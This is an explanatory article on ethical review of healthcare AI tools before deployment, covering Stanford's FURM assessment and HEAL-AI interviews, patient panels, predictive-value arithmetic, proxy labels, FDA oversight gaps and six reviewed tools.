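# Ethical review of healthcare AI before deployment: finding mismatches between a model's goals, its stakeholders and its patients

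## What is reviewed before a health system switches on an AI tool

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to find patients who may have an undiagnosed disease, who may deteriorate in the next few hours, or whose records may lack a billing code. A health system (an organisation that runs hospitals and clinics and decides which AI tools they use) can examine such a tool before go-live, when its output starts to reach staff or patients and can change care. Part of this examination is technical and covers whether the software runs on the hospital's computers, how accurate it is and what it costs. In an ethical review, the reviewers ask whether the people who build the tool, the people who use it and the people subject to it want the same things from it. They also compare the patients the tool will reach with its stated goal, meaning what its proposers say it is for and whom they intend it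 to help.

Reviews of this kind are fairly recent. In *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications* (2020), Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner complained that people had been spotting ethical problems in medical machine learning piecemeal and after the fact. They proposed that reviewers instead examine every stage of a tool's life, from the first idea to daily use, for decisions that depend on value judgments. Stanford Health Care, a health system in California, built that idea into a routine procedure called the FURM assessment, which covers whether a tool is fair, useful and reliable. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues explain in *Standing on FURM ground* (2024) that every AI system proposed for deployment there must go through one.

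### From a score to a decision about a patient

A prediction model takes in data from a patient's record and returns a score, usually the probability that the patient has a condition or soon will. Someone sets a threshold, and the tool flags patients who score above it. A person then has to notice the flag and act on it.

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple case, an intensive-care model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within twelve hours. Staff get a warning only when the prediction is above a threshold, so a patient the model misses looks the same on the screen as a patient who is fine.

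Callahan and colleagues treat a tool's effect as depending jointly on the score, the rule for acting on it, the staff's capacity to act, and the good or harm the action does. Capacity is easy to forget. *From behavioral signals to therapy management* describes a pilot, run from August 2025 to March 2026, in which a model made daily predictions about roughly 1,500 patients from data on how they used their therapy. Even with a very strict threshold of 0.999, the model flagged 833 different people over the period. The team had time to review about two cases a day and reviewed 175 people, roughly one in five of those flagged. Whether a flagged patient was reviewed therefore depended on the rule for choosing cases, which the model's accuracy does not measure.

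The action a flag triggers also matters. In *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments*, 25.6% of the patients the model flags have a recorded history of self-harm. If a flag prompts the doctor to ask one extra question, which takes about thirty seconds, then three needless questions for each useful one is a small burden, though the question is sensitive. If a flag triggers a formal psychiatric consultation, about three quarters of those consultations go to people without that recorded history, and the model could overload a small psychiatric service.

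Char and colleagues count clinicians' attention among the resources a tool uses up. They worry that staff may ignore yet another alert or, conversely, defer to an output that the tool's makers described as only advisory.

Generative tools, which write text such as a draft reply to a patient's message, often have no score or threshold of this kind, so the accuracy measures below do not directly apply to them. Questions about who benefits and who is responsible for errors still apply.

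### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 0.8. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag, is also 0.8. The tool then flags 80 of the 100 people who have the disease and misses 20, and it wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who don't. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 80/260, or about 0.31, so more than two thirds of the people it flags don't have the disease.

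The reason is that healthy people outnumber ill ones by nine to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces a lot of false flags. If *p* is the prevalence, the share of people screened who have the condition, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

and the PPV moves with *p* even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed at 0.8:

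| People with the disease, per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 0.63 |

A vendor that tested a tool in a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, can accurately report a positive predictive value (PPV) that the tool will not reach in a primary care practice, where the disease is less common.

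Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If the tool in the example is well calibrated, the scores of the 260 flagged people average about 0.31. Those of the 740 unflagged people average about 0.03, since 20 of them are ill. A model can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance by doubling everyone's risk. A doctor who means to treat people above a 10% risk would then be treating people whose real risk is 5%. (Char and colleagues use the word differently, for the choice of the cut-point itself.)

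Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. Char and colleagues call the choice of threshold a value judgment by the designer. This seems right, because nobody can calculate how many needless tests one earlier diagnosis is worth without first deciding how much each matters.

*Development and Internal Validation of an Electronic Medical Record–Based Machine Learning Model* describes a model that identifies frailty in hospital patients. Its developers set the threshold at 0.20 to favour sensitivity. The model found 87% of the frail patients (1,647 of 1,886), but it flagged 62% of all admissions, and only 49% of the flagged patients were frail. Those figures imply a specificity of about one half. The developers think this may be acceptable where a flag leads to an assessment rather than a diagnosis, and that the best threshold probably depends on local resources.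 *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of tools that warn of life-threatening reactions to infection, similarly advises hospitals to consider their intensive-care beds and staffing when they set alert thresholds.

A staff shortage can negate the choice of threshold. If the clinic in the 1,000-person example can see only 100 of the 260 flagged people, and takes them in order of arrival, it will reach about 31 of the 80 who are ill. Seeing those with the highest scores first should reach more of them, though how many more depends on the model.

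### Who has a stake in the tool

Char and colleagues list patients, clinicians, engineers, companies, healthcare organisations, payers (the insurers and public programmes that pay for care) and regulators. These groups want different things. According to Ghassemi and Mohamed (2022), in *Machine learning and health need better values*, providers look for efficiency and cost-effectiveness, patients look for the value of care, and developers have commercial interests.

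Stakeholders' interests differ, for example, when a tool's flag leads to a test. The hospital may earn money from the test, the payer loses money, and a healthy patient spends an afternoon on a test they didn't need. The administrator who counts the tests and the clinician who has to explain them to patients may disagree about whether the tool is working.

Blame is another point of conflict. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers were lobbying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices built on generative AI. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). A hospital that switches on such a device before this is settled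 is asking its doctors to carry a risk that their representatives say belongs with the makers.

A value mismatch, which Callahan and colleagues call a "value collision", is a disagreement between stakeholder groups about a design or deployment choice with ethical consequences. It can arise without bad faith, but Char and colleagues still want developers to disclose financial interests. Their own article discloses that co-author Abràmoff founded and runs a company that makes diagnostic AI.

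### Four kinds of mismatch

The patients whose records or images a model learned from (the training population) may differ from the patients on whom a given site will use the tool (the deployment population). Hoche and colleagues call this "training-serving skew". Their own training data came from one hospital in Bern, 65% of the patients were male, and the data did not include ethnicity or socio-economic status. Another hospital could not use those data to check how well the model performs for the ethnic groups it serves.

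The patients a tool reaches may also differ from those named in its stated goal. The proposers of a Stanford tool for leg-artery disease wanted to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who are not white men, but the reviewers' data suggested that most of the patients it would reach were white. This gap and the gap between training and deployment populations are both population mismatches.

Another item to review is the proxy label, a recorded quantity that the model predicts in place of what its designers want to know. Ghassemi and Mohamed describe an algorithm for allocating extra care that discriminated against Black patients because it predicted spending instead of need. Proxies can also fail for purely clinical reasons. Hoche and colleagues had no recorded diagnosis of circulatory failure to train on, so they used a blood test together with low blood pressure. They found that this proxy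 may be inaccurate for neurological patients, whose doctors use drugs to keep their blood pressure up.

Finally, one stakeholder's aim may conflict with another's. A tool that helps a hospital document and code inpatient care more fully could increase what the hospital bills and, as Callahan and colleagues note, what patients pay out of pocket.

A gap between the stated goal and the deployment population can exist even when the model is equally accurate for everyone. The 1,000 people in the earlier example might include 800 from a majority group and 200 from the group that the proposers want to help, with one in ten ill in each group and sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 for both. The tool would then find 64 of the 80 cases in the majority group and 16 of the 20 in the smaller one. Comparing accuracy between the groups would show no difference, yet four fifths of the cases found and four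 fifths of the false flags would be in the majority group, which the stated goal does not mention.

If follow-up appointments are plentiful, this is arguably harmless, because 16 people in the smaller group get a chance of an earlier diagnosis and the 64 in the majority group take nothing away from them. But if the clinic has 100 places and fills them as people come, about 80 go to the majority group, and only about six of the smaller group's 20 cases get seen. The hospital would also struggle to show that the tool works for the people it was supposed to help, because with 20 cases, an observed sensitivity of 0.8 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere between roughly 0.58 and 0.92. Retraining the model would fix neither problem, but running it in different clinics might help, as might admitting that the real goal is broader than the stated one.

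### Device clearance and research ethics review

When a manufacturer wants to sell a medical device in the United States, the FDA looks at the product and its intended use. The usual route to market, 510(k), requires "substantial equivalence", which broadly means that the new device has the same intended use as an existing one and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Of the 691 AI devices counted in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 (96.7%) took that route.

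The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. Such guidance is not binding, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the document was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the coming fiscal year. The tool in the 1,000-person example already benefits groups similarly, so a manufacturer could document this fully without addressing the mismatch with a hospital's stated goal.

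A hospital often lacks the data to compare its own patients with those in the manufacturer's studies. Of the 691 devices in the count, only 31 (4.5%) had reported demographic characteristics, and 127 had reported study locations. Reporting looks better in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of their public summaries, 77 gave data on sex or on race and ethnicity, but only 26 (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity.

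The FDA never reviews some tools. In 2016 Congress exempted certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. According to a summary in the National Law Review, software probably falls outside device regulation if it works from the kind of patient data doctors routinely use, suggests choices instead of giving orders, and explains its suggestions so that a doctor can check them. Software that interprets images or issues urgent directives is probably still regulated as a device. The FDA revised its reading of the exemption in January 2026, and McDermott Will & Schulte told clients in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that the change lets more products reach the market without premarket review. The hospital's own review may be the only one such a product gets before go-live.

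Research ethics committees protect people who take part in research. They weigh the risks to participants and look at how researchers obtain consent. They review a project because it studies people. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* were both done without ethics approval, on the ground that research on public documents involves no human participants. A hospital that buys a tool and uses it in ordinary care may likewise have no study to submit. If the hospital does run a trial, the committee considers the people who enrol, and it need not check whether the proposers' stated goal fits everyone the tool will later reach.

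The health system is better placed to make that comparison because it holds the records. Stanford's reviewers ask whether the data behind a model "fairly represent the patient population at the deploying organization" and who will take responsibility for the model's performance once it is running. But a health system is not a neutral judge of the answers, because it may have built the tool or may stand to earn from it. Char and colleagues' call for disclosure also covers organisations whose operational interests diverge from those of their patients.

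## Interviews and patient panels that find where stakeholders disagree

Stanford's reviewers interview people to find out what patients want from a tool and what the nurses and doctors who would have to act on its flags think of it. A health system's records can show which patients the tool would reach, but not these views. The reviewers have a specific theory about what to listen for in the interviews.

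Char argues in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations* that ethical problems are most likely to emerge at the decisions that stakeholder groups would make differently. People who design and install a tool make many decisions, such as what it predicts, who sees the score and what happens to a flagged patient. How someone makes such a decision, or would want others to make it, reflects what that person values. A reviewer can look for disagreements before go-live by asking each group about these decisions.

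If a tool predicts which patients will miss their appointments, a clinic manager might want to double-book the slots of flagged patients, while a flagged patient might prefer a phone call or help with transport. A reviewer can find this conflict by asking both what should happen after a flag, even if neither sees it as an ethical question. The reviewer will then know that someone has to choose between two incompatible answers.

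This rule of thumb can fail because some disagreements are harmless, and because everyone can agree on a bad decision. The algorithm that allocated extra care by predicting spending would have been hard to catch by looking for disagreement if managers, doctors and patients had all assumed that spending was a fair stand-in for need.

### Which decisions to ask about

Char and colleagues supply a list of decisions by following a tool through conception, development, calibration and implementation, with evaluation and oversight alongside.

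Designers decide what the tool is for at the conception stage, and they should declare that goal so that clinicians and patients can judge whether they support it. They should also declare whether the tool keeps learning from new patients after deployment, which makes it harder to evaluate, and whether it acts without a clinician interpreting its output, which affects who is liable for a mistake.

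The ethical questions about development mostly concern the training data. One danger is a self-fulfilling prediction. If doctors usually withdraw treatment from patients with a certain severe injury, the records will make the injury look nearly always fatal. A model trained on those records will predict death, doctors who see the prediction will withdraw treatment more often, and nobody will learn how many patients could have survived. Char and colleagues also ask who should profit from the data, since patients' premiums and co-payments paid for much of it and clinicians' interpretations of scans and biopsies add to its value.

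They include the choice of threshold under calibration, along with "determinability", their term for whether the tool returns a usable result at all. If a tool has a sensitivity of 0.8 among the patients it can score, but can't score 30% of the patients in one group, it finds only 56% of the ill people in that group. A table of accuracy among scored patients would not show this shortfall.

A tool's accuracy typically falls once it is in use, because real data are messier than test data and staff make mistakes. Software that helps doctors read mammograms looked valuable in early studies but did not show a benefit in practice. People may also start using a tool for something it wasn't designed to do. A patient might think an automated check for diabetic eye disease is a full eye examination.

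Char and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, that it doesn't settle who is responsible for what, and that finding an ethical problem is only a first step towards resolving it. In *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020) raise the more basic objection that the pipeline gives too much room to technical design and too little to core ethical questions. They argue that whether a tool can be accurate and well supervised at reasonable cost is a question of feasibility, because nobody seriously disputes that it should be.

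This objection seems about half right. People do disagree about accuracy when they have to trade missed cases against false flags, and that disagreement is ethical. But a reviewer could examine every stage of the pipeline and write pages about data quality without finding out whether patients want the tool. Char, Abramoff and Feudtner concede in the subtitle of their reply to commentators, *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, that such a framework is "never comprehensive". Interviews partly answer the objection because the people interviewed can raise issues that aren't on the framework's list.

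### A test on a model that predicts death

In advance care planning, a seriously ill patient and a clinician discuss the prognosis and what the patient wants from care. The purpose, according to Stanford Medicine's *HIMSS Davies Award Case Study* (2023), is to let patients receive care consistent with their values. Clinicians often need a prompt to start the conversation, and a model that predicts which patients are likely to die can provide one.

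Char presents a case study of such a model, published with Cagliero and others in 2023. The team interviewed 17 people, drawn from the model's designers, the clinicians who would use it, administrators and patients. They took their themes from the transcripts instead of starting with a fixed list, and they found five value mismatches:

- how the model's output should enter end-of-life care, including how staff introduce it
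- who should receive the prediction
- how to trade off the benefits against the harms
- whether the designers have a fiduciary relationship with patients and clinicians, meaning a duty to put those people's interests ahead of their own, as a doctor has towards a patient
- whether and how to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage, before it is finished

Patients, clinicians and designers disagreed about who should receive the prediction. Patients and designers also disagreed about what to do when the prediction is right but a planning conversation would be inappropriate. This second disagreement reflects a problem with the proxy label, since a model could predict every death correctly and still send clinicians to some of the wrong patients. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a systematic review, notes that mortality is only a proxy for the need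 for palliative care, which is much harder to define, and that the time until a patient deteriorates is usually more relevant.

Clinicians and designers disagreed about using the prediction for other purposes. One interviewee whom Char quotes was disgusted at being asked to predict which patients had 24 hours or less to live. The people asking wanted to keep those patients under observation rather than formally admit them, so that their deaths wouldn't count as deaths. The 2020 article by Char and colleagues mentions almost the same misuse, a mortality model co-opted to limit a hospital's death statistics, as one that reviewers might predict. A reviewer could therefore have thought of it without interviews, but the interview revealed that somebody had actually asked, which is a much better reason to act.

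After the interviews, the design team set three priorities: to look at other ways of fitting the model into clinical work, to make clear that they had evaluated the prediction only as a sign that a patient might need advance care planning, and to shield the research from scrutiny until they had completed studies with defined endpoints.

Stating the purpose clearly is a sensible response to requests like the one above, though it won't stop an administrator who has access to the scores. Shielding the research is harder to assess, because early news coverage can mislead people, but the designers also have the most to gain from being left alone. Two of the five disagreements, about who receives the prediction and what the designers owe to patients, have no obvious counterpart among the priorities. The interviews seem to have been better at finding disagreements than at settling them, which is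 roughly what was promised in the 2020 article.

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) addressed a separate question. They used an audit to examine whether such a model works equally well for different patients in advance care planning.

### How Stanford runs the interviews now

Stanford has since turned the method into a routine service. The Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI), which Char directs with the law and health policy professor Michelle Mello, does the ethical part of each FURM assessment. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes a procedure that a small team with little technical expertise can finish in 30 days.

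The team starts with an intake interview to learn how the tool works and where it would fit into clinical work. It then interviews people from three groups: the proposers (developers and the clinicians leading the plan), the staff who would use the tool or are already piloting it, and current or former patients. The team speaks with eight to ten people per tool. The interviewers ask about expected benefits and burdens, privacy, consent, cost, bias and how staff would interact with the tool.

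The team also gives a focus group of patients a plain-English explanation of what the proposed tool does, why its proposers value it, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. The patients then discuss, on a moderated video call, what could go wrong and how they would want the hospital to handle it. For example, the team asks them how to divide a predictive tool's errors between false positives and false negatives, a value judgment that designers otherwise make when they set a threshold.

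The team sorts the transcripts by theme, drafts a report with recommendations and discusses it internally. The patient panel and a panel of AI ethics experts review the draft. The final report goes to the proposers and to Stanford Health Care's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the project goes ahead. According to HEAL-AI, the assessments sometimes help the organisation say no.

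The lab also coaches the proposers to make "the strongest possible case" for their plan. This probably improves the plans, and proposers may be more open with a coach than with an inspector. But coaching can conflict with the lab's job as a reviewer, because someone who has spent a month helping a team strengthen its case may find it awkward to tell the committee that the tool isn't worth having.

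### Who sits on the patient panel

The focus groups draw on a standing panel. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, ten volunteers joined in fall 2024, all from a Stanford programme for patients and families who work with the hospital. They differ in health conditions, disability, race, age and profession. Some had long careers in computer science, and others were learning about AI for the first time. The lab taught them the basics of AI in person, offers them further events, and pays them for their time.

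Accounts of the panel's size differ. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* puts the number of patients recruited at 14. The panel may have grown, or 14 may be everyone the lab has ever recruited, including people who left, but neither account explains the difference. It is safest to say that ten people started in 2024 and the lab had recruited 14 by 2026.

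The accounts also describe the schedule differently, but the two descriptions are compatible. Stanford Law School mentions monthly focus groups, and HEAL-AI describes each member joining a group of four "every couple of months". If four of the ten members meet each month, each member attends every two and a half months on average. About four patients therefore discuss any single tool, though the whole panel can comment on the draft report.

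### What patients have added

Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) conclude from Stanford's experience in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that involving patients is feasible and valuable. They report that it has not delayed assessments. They think people who have spent a lot of time in the hospital can point out problems in the clinical workflows a tool would become part of.

STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (May 2026) describes one panel member, Eric Gries, who cared for his wife while she lived with a mechanical heart pump and then received a heart transplant. He later cared for his brother-in-law, who had also received a heart transplant. A caregiver like him sees what happens on a ward at night and over weeks, which a software developer usually doesn't.

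Patients have influenced decisions on subjects including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, according to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*. Blood draws are perhaps the most telling example, because someone planning a prediction tool may think of a blood test as a source of data, while a patient may think of it as being woken up. Patients who raise alert fatigue add weight to a known problem, one that clinicians complain about constantly and the 2020 pipeline article already discusses.

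This is weak evidence that patients find issues staff miss. A stronger test would record what the proposers and clinicians had already identified before the panel met, and count what the patients added. It would also help if someone independent of the panel did the counting, since Mello and Char run it and their two co-authors on the editorial are patients who sit on it.

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three sample reports from the lab, along with templates for analysing transcripts and tracking interviews. The reports cover RadiRead, which helps radiologists write up scans; Copilot, which drafts notes from clinic visits; and a tool that predicts whether the hospital can successfully appeal an insurer's refusal to pay and drafts the appeal letter. All three tools draft text, and interviews are fairly easy to adapt to such tools because a patient can have a view about software that listens to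 a consultation without knowing how accurate it is.

### Whether anyone needs the tool

A review shortly before deployment comes after the biggest decision, which is what tool to build. For *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten machine learning researchers and eleven physicians from six US academic institutions. The interviewers asked broad questions and didn't steer people towards any stage of development, yet 18 of the 21 brought up the earliest stage, when someone picks a health problem and turns it into a task for a model.

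The interviewees worried that developers pick problems for the wrong reasons. One researcher admitted tending to think "this is a great machine learning problem" because it is intellectually interesting. A physician said the innovation may not be what patients most need at that moment. The interviewees suggested involving physicians and a wider range of other people earlier.

Physicians and researchers largely shared the concern that the incentives of machine learning research fit badly with patient care. A reviewer who looked only for disagreement between the two groups could have missed what worried most of them. In practice, a competent interviewer would record the concern anyway, but then the review relies on people to volunteer problems, and the theory about colliding values contributes little to finding them.

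Stanford researchers had funding to develop AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Char reports that their interviews revealed no clear use for the tool, a problem that an accuracy test would not have detected. Stanford Health Care had no dedicated response team for the condition, so no clinical service was responsible for managing it or had targets to meet, and different clinicians faced different difficulties.

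### Telling patients, and following up a positive result

Clinicians and patients may disagree about whether a hospital should tell patients that it is using AI. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference in three focus groups at the Texas Medical Center, a complex of more than 60 institutions in Houston. The 19 participants also disagreed about whether a clinician should take full responsibility for an error caused by AI.

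The patients' side of the disagreement about notification came from two patient advocates, who both attended the third session, on integrating AI into care. The sessions on what to develop and on how staff use AI had no patient advocates, even though participants complained that patients have little say in decisions about development. Recruitment was hard in general. For example, the researchers contacted 53 people for the second session and three took part.

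The study shows that the disagreement exists but gives almost no evidence of how common each view is. Texas has settled part of the question of what to tell patients. Its Senate Bill 1188 requires health care workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis. Hospitals still have to decide whether to disclose tools that draft messages or predict missed appointments. HEAL-AI's directors have used their interviews with patients and others to write recommendations on whether a health system should ask patients for permission, only tell them, or do neither.

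The Texas participants also worried that developers validate tools mainly in well-resourced centres like their own. They discussed a widely used sepsis model whose poor validation in other settings led to alarm fatigue and made clinicians less trusting of it and of later tools. The participants recognised this population mismatch without a statistical audit, but they knew about it because the tool had already failed.

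Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, looked for disagreement in a more structured way, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, respond again and then meet. The researchers invited 24 people and 14 agreed, including clinicians, ethicists, policy experts, someone from industry and two patient advocates. The panel considered trials of a tool that checks young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. In the example, young people from minority groups and poorer families were less likely to get the recommended screening and more likely to have the disease.

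The experts disagreed about what a screening tool is worth if a child who tests positive can't get treatment. One asked whether researchers could "just sit back and watch" how many of these children see an eye specialist, or had to step in and make the appointments. Another thought it dangerous to count lack of treatment against the tool, since the same argument could lead a clinic to stop screening people without insurance. Some feared a two-tier system in which richer patients see a specialist and poorer ones get only the AI.

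By the second round, the panel strongly agreed on nine statements, moderately agreed on two and remained divided on four. Strong agreement meant at least 80%. Only ten people answered that round, so a statement rated by all ten needed eight votes to qualify. The final recommendations were that investigators should assess bias before deployment, compare the tool with existing care and consider whether patients can get care after a positive result.

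A hospital could use that last recommendation directly. It addresses the same problem faced by the clinic with 100 places and 260 flagged patients, and the Delphi panel reached it by debating one tool, without any local data. Only the hospital can find out how many eye appointments are free.

### What small groups of volunteers miss

Groups of this size are normal for interview research. For instance, Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about AI in palliative care, six of them patients, for *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*. Interviewers want to know which concerns exist, and they often stop when new interviews produce no new themes, as Kim and colleagues did. Researchers use surveys to measure how many people hold each view.

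That is a fair defence, but a small group can also fail to find a concern at all. If a share *q* of patients have a concern, and a reviewer picks *n* patients at random, the chance that at least one of them has it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

| Share of patients with the concern | Focus group of 4 | Panel of 10 | Panel of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 51% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 77% |
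| 30% | 76% | 97% | 99% |

Four patients will probably bring up something that bothers a third of all patients, but probably miss something that bothers one in ten. These figures are optimistic, since they assume that anyone with a concern thinks of it and says it aloud. Having the whole panel review the draft helps a lot.

They also assume random selection, which is the more serious problem. Stanford chose its panel from people who already volunteer with the hospital. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a 2026 article about Singapore, warns that recruiting whoever is convenient from advocacy communities tends to bring in patients who understand health information well, are comfortable with technology and are already established in the health system. If only people outside the system have a concern, *q* is zero for the panel, and adding members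 from the same source won't reveal it.

*Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, a 2025 article about health chatbots, observes that the people most in need, such as those who are very ill, are the hardest to include, and that researchers tend to hold most of the power over the patients who do take part. The difficulty of including very ill people matters for a tool that prompts conversations about dying, because they are the patients it will be used for.

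Stanford's panel seems better than having no panel, which is the usual alternative. Mello and colleagues say that US healthcare organisations largely exclude patients from decisions about AI. Trained members who stay for years can probably also ask harder questions than someone seeing a tool for the first time. These advantages don't help when a tool's stated goal is to reach people whom the health system currently misses. For such a tool, reviewers would need to recruit outside the panel, for instance through community clinics.

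Panel members are also unlikely to detect a population mismatch, because they learn about the tool from an explanation based on what its proposers know. If the proposers say that it will help underserved patients and nobody has counted the patients it would flag, a panel of four people on a video call cannot tell whether the claim is wrong. Panel members can say whether the goal matters to them, and interviewers can get the proposers to state that goal precisely enough for someone to check.

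It is also unclear whether interviews find more than a good checklist would, and a checklist costs much less. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, includes an example very close to Stanford's case study, in which a model predicts deaths in hospital to prompt palliative referrals. Someone applying the checklist would ask whether mortality is an acceptable proxy for need, how staff communicate the risk, whether the prediction could be self-fulfilling, and who is responsible for a false positive. Those questions cover a fair amount of what the 17 interviews found. The checklist doesn't obviously cover news coverage of unfinished research, and it wouldn't have revealed the request to keep dying patients out of the death statistics.

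The comparison is a bit unfair to the interviews, because the checklist came out three years after the case study, and checklist writers learn from earlier cases. Interviews may be most useful for new kinds of tool. Once reviewers have assessed ten note-taking tools, a list of the usual problems and a short conversation with local staff might do almost as well. Nobody has tested this. A health system could test it by having one reviewer assess each proposal with a checklist while a separate team runs the interviews, then checking which had anticipated the problems that appeared after the tools went live.

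Char lists related open questions: whether the recommendations lead anyone to act, whether designers, health systems and patients find them helpful, and whether the procedure would work in health systems with different resources.

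## Six published reviews at Stanford Health Care

People outside a hospital can't easily tell whether a review's recommendations lead anyone to act. The best public record is a set of six reviews that Callahan and colleagues summarised in 2024. They also published the full report of one, the review of the tool for leg-artery disease, with placeholders for the dollar amounts and most of the patient counts. The reviews predate Stanford's patient panel. In the leg-artery review, the ethics team spoke only to the people designing the tool, whereas HEAL-AI now interviews users and patients as well.

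### Three stages

A FURM assessment starts when somebody brings the data science team a proposal. This may be a clinician with a problem, a researcher with a model or a company with a product. Stage 1, "What and Why", is about whether the hospital should use the tool at all, and the team can do it before anyone has built a model. It has four parts:

- a definition of the problem, the patients and the intended use, with a diagram of who does what after a flag
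- a simulation of how much good the tool would do with the staff available
- a financial projection
- the ethical considerations

In stage 2, "How", the team specifies what the model predicts and how to train and test it, plans how to run it on the hospital's computers, and names the people who will own it, including someone responsible for the budget. In stage 3, "Impact", the team plans a silent deployment (running the model while hiding its output from staff), then a trial in which staff see the output, followed by regular monitoring. The team also sets the conditions for updating or retiring the model.

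Each stage ends with a recommendation. When the team advises against a tool, it tells the proposers what changes might reverse the advice. The team had enough staff to finish about one stage of one assessment a month and aimed to bring three to five tools into use each year. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a model into clinical work costs more than $200,000, so a month of review is probably cheap by comparison.

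Some uses are now exempt from assessment. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, gives the example of transcribing Zoom meetings.

### Seven principles

Reviewers organise the ethics interviews around seven principles. Under equity, they ask whether the developers built and tested the model on data that fairly represent the hospital's patients, and whether there is reason to worry that it performs better for some groups than for others. They also ask whether the model could affect equity in other ways, such as by raising patients' costs or disadvantaging particular patients.

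The other six principles cover the following questions:

| Principle | What the reviewers ask |
| --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the model's performance, and how badly could a failure hurt the organisation? |
| Traceability | Can outsiders inspect and audit the methods? |
| Reliability | Has anyone tested the model for safety in a similar setting? |
| Governance | Can staff detect harm and switch the model off? |
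| Nonmaleficence | What is the evidence that patients will do better, and what happens to them in the worst case? |
| Autonomy | Does the model help or hinder patients' own decisions, and what should the hospital tell them? |

None of the equity questions directly addresses whether a tool will reach the patients its proposers say they want to help. In the leg-artery review, the reviewers noticed this mismatch on their own.

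### The six tools

Callahan and colleagues completed stage 1 for all six tools. They had completed stages 2 and 3 only for the leg-artery tool.

| Tool | Patients affected a year | Finances | Ethical finding | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening for leg-artery disease | About 1,400 | Sustainable | The goal concerns non-white, non-male patients, but most of those reached would be white | Advanced |
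| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustainable | It is unclear who would manage the scores; most patients reached would be white, so benefits and harms in minoritized groups need monitoring | Not advanced, no reason given |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | May favour patients who tend to seek care | Not advanced: costly for the number helped |
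| Detecting heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | Might reduce other patients' access to a heart test | Not advanced: too few patients |
| Improving documentation and coding of inpatient care | About 35,000 | Sustainable | Could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs | Advanced |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No clinical testing, and no clear idea of what safety testing would involve | Not advanced: errors too costly |

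The cancer tool's proposers wanted to predict which patients would make an unplanned visit to the emergency department, so that nurses could contact them beforehand. The developers trained the model on patients who had gone to the emergency department, so the reviewers worried that it would direct nurses towards people who are more inclined to seek care.

Suppose 20 people in each of two groups of 100 cancer patients become seriously ill at home. In one group, 16 of the 20 go to the emergency department. In the other, where more people live far away or fear the bill, only eight go. A model that predicts visits perfectly will give the groups average risks of 16% and 8%, and nurses who call patients in order of risk will mostly call the first group. A subgroup audit that uses visits as the outcome won't detect this, because the predictions match the visits in both groups. Detecting it would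 require information about the people who were ill and stayed at home.

The hospital might not see this as an error. If it wants fewer emergency visits, there is no visit to prevent when a patient stays at home. The patient presumably wants to avoid getting ill enough to need emergency care, so emergency visits, as a proxy label, fit the hospital's aim better than the patient's.

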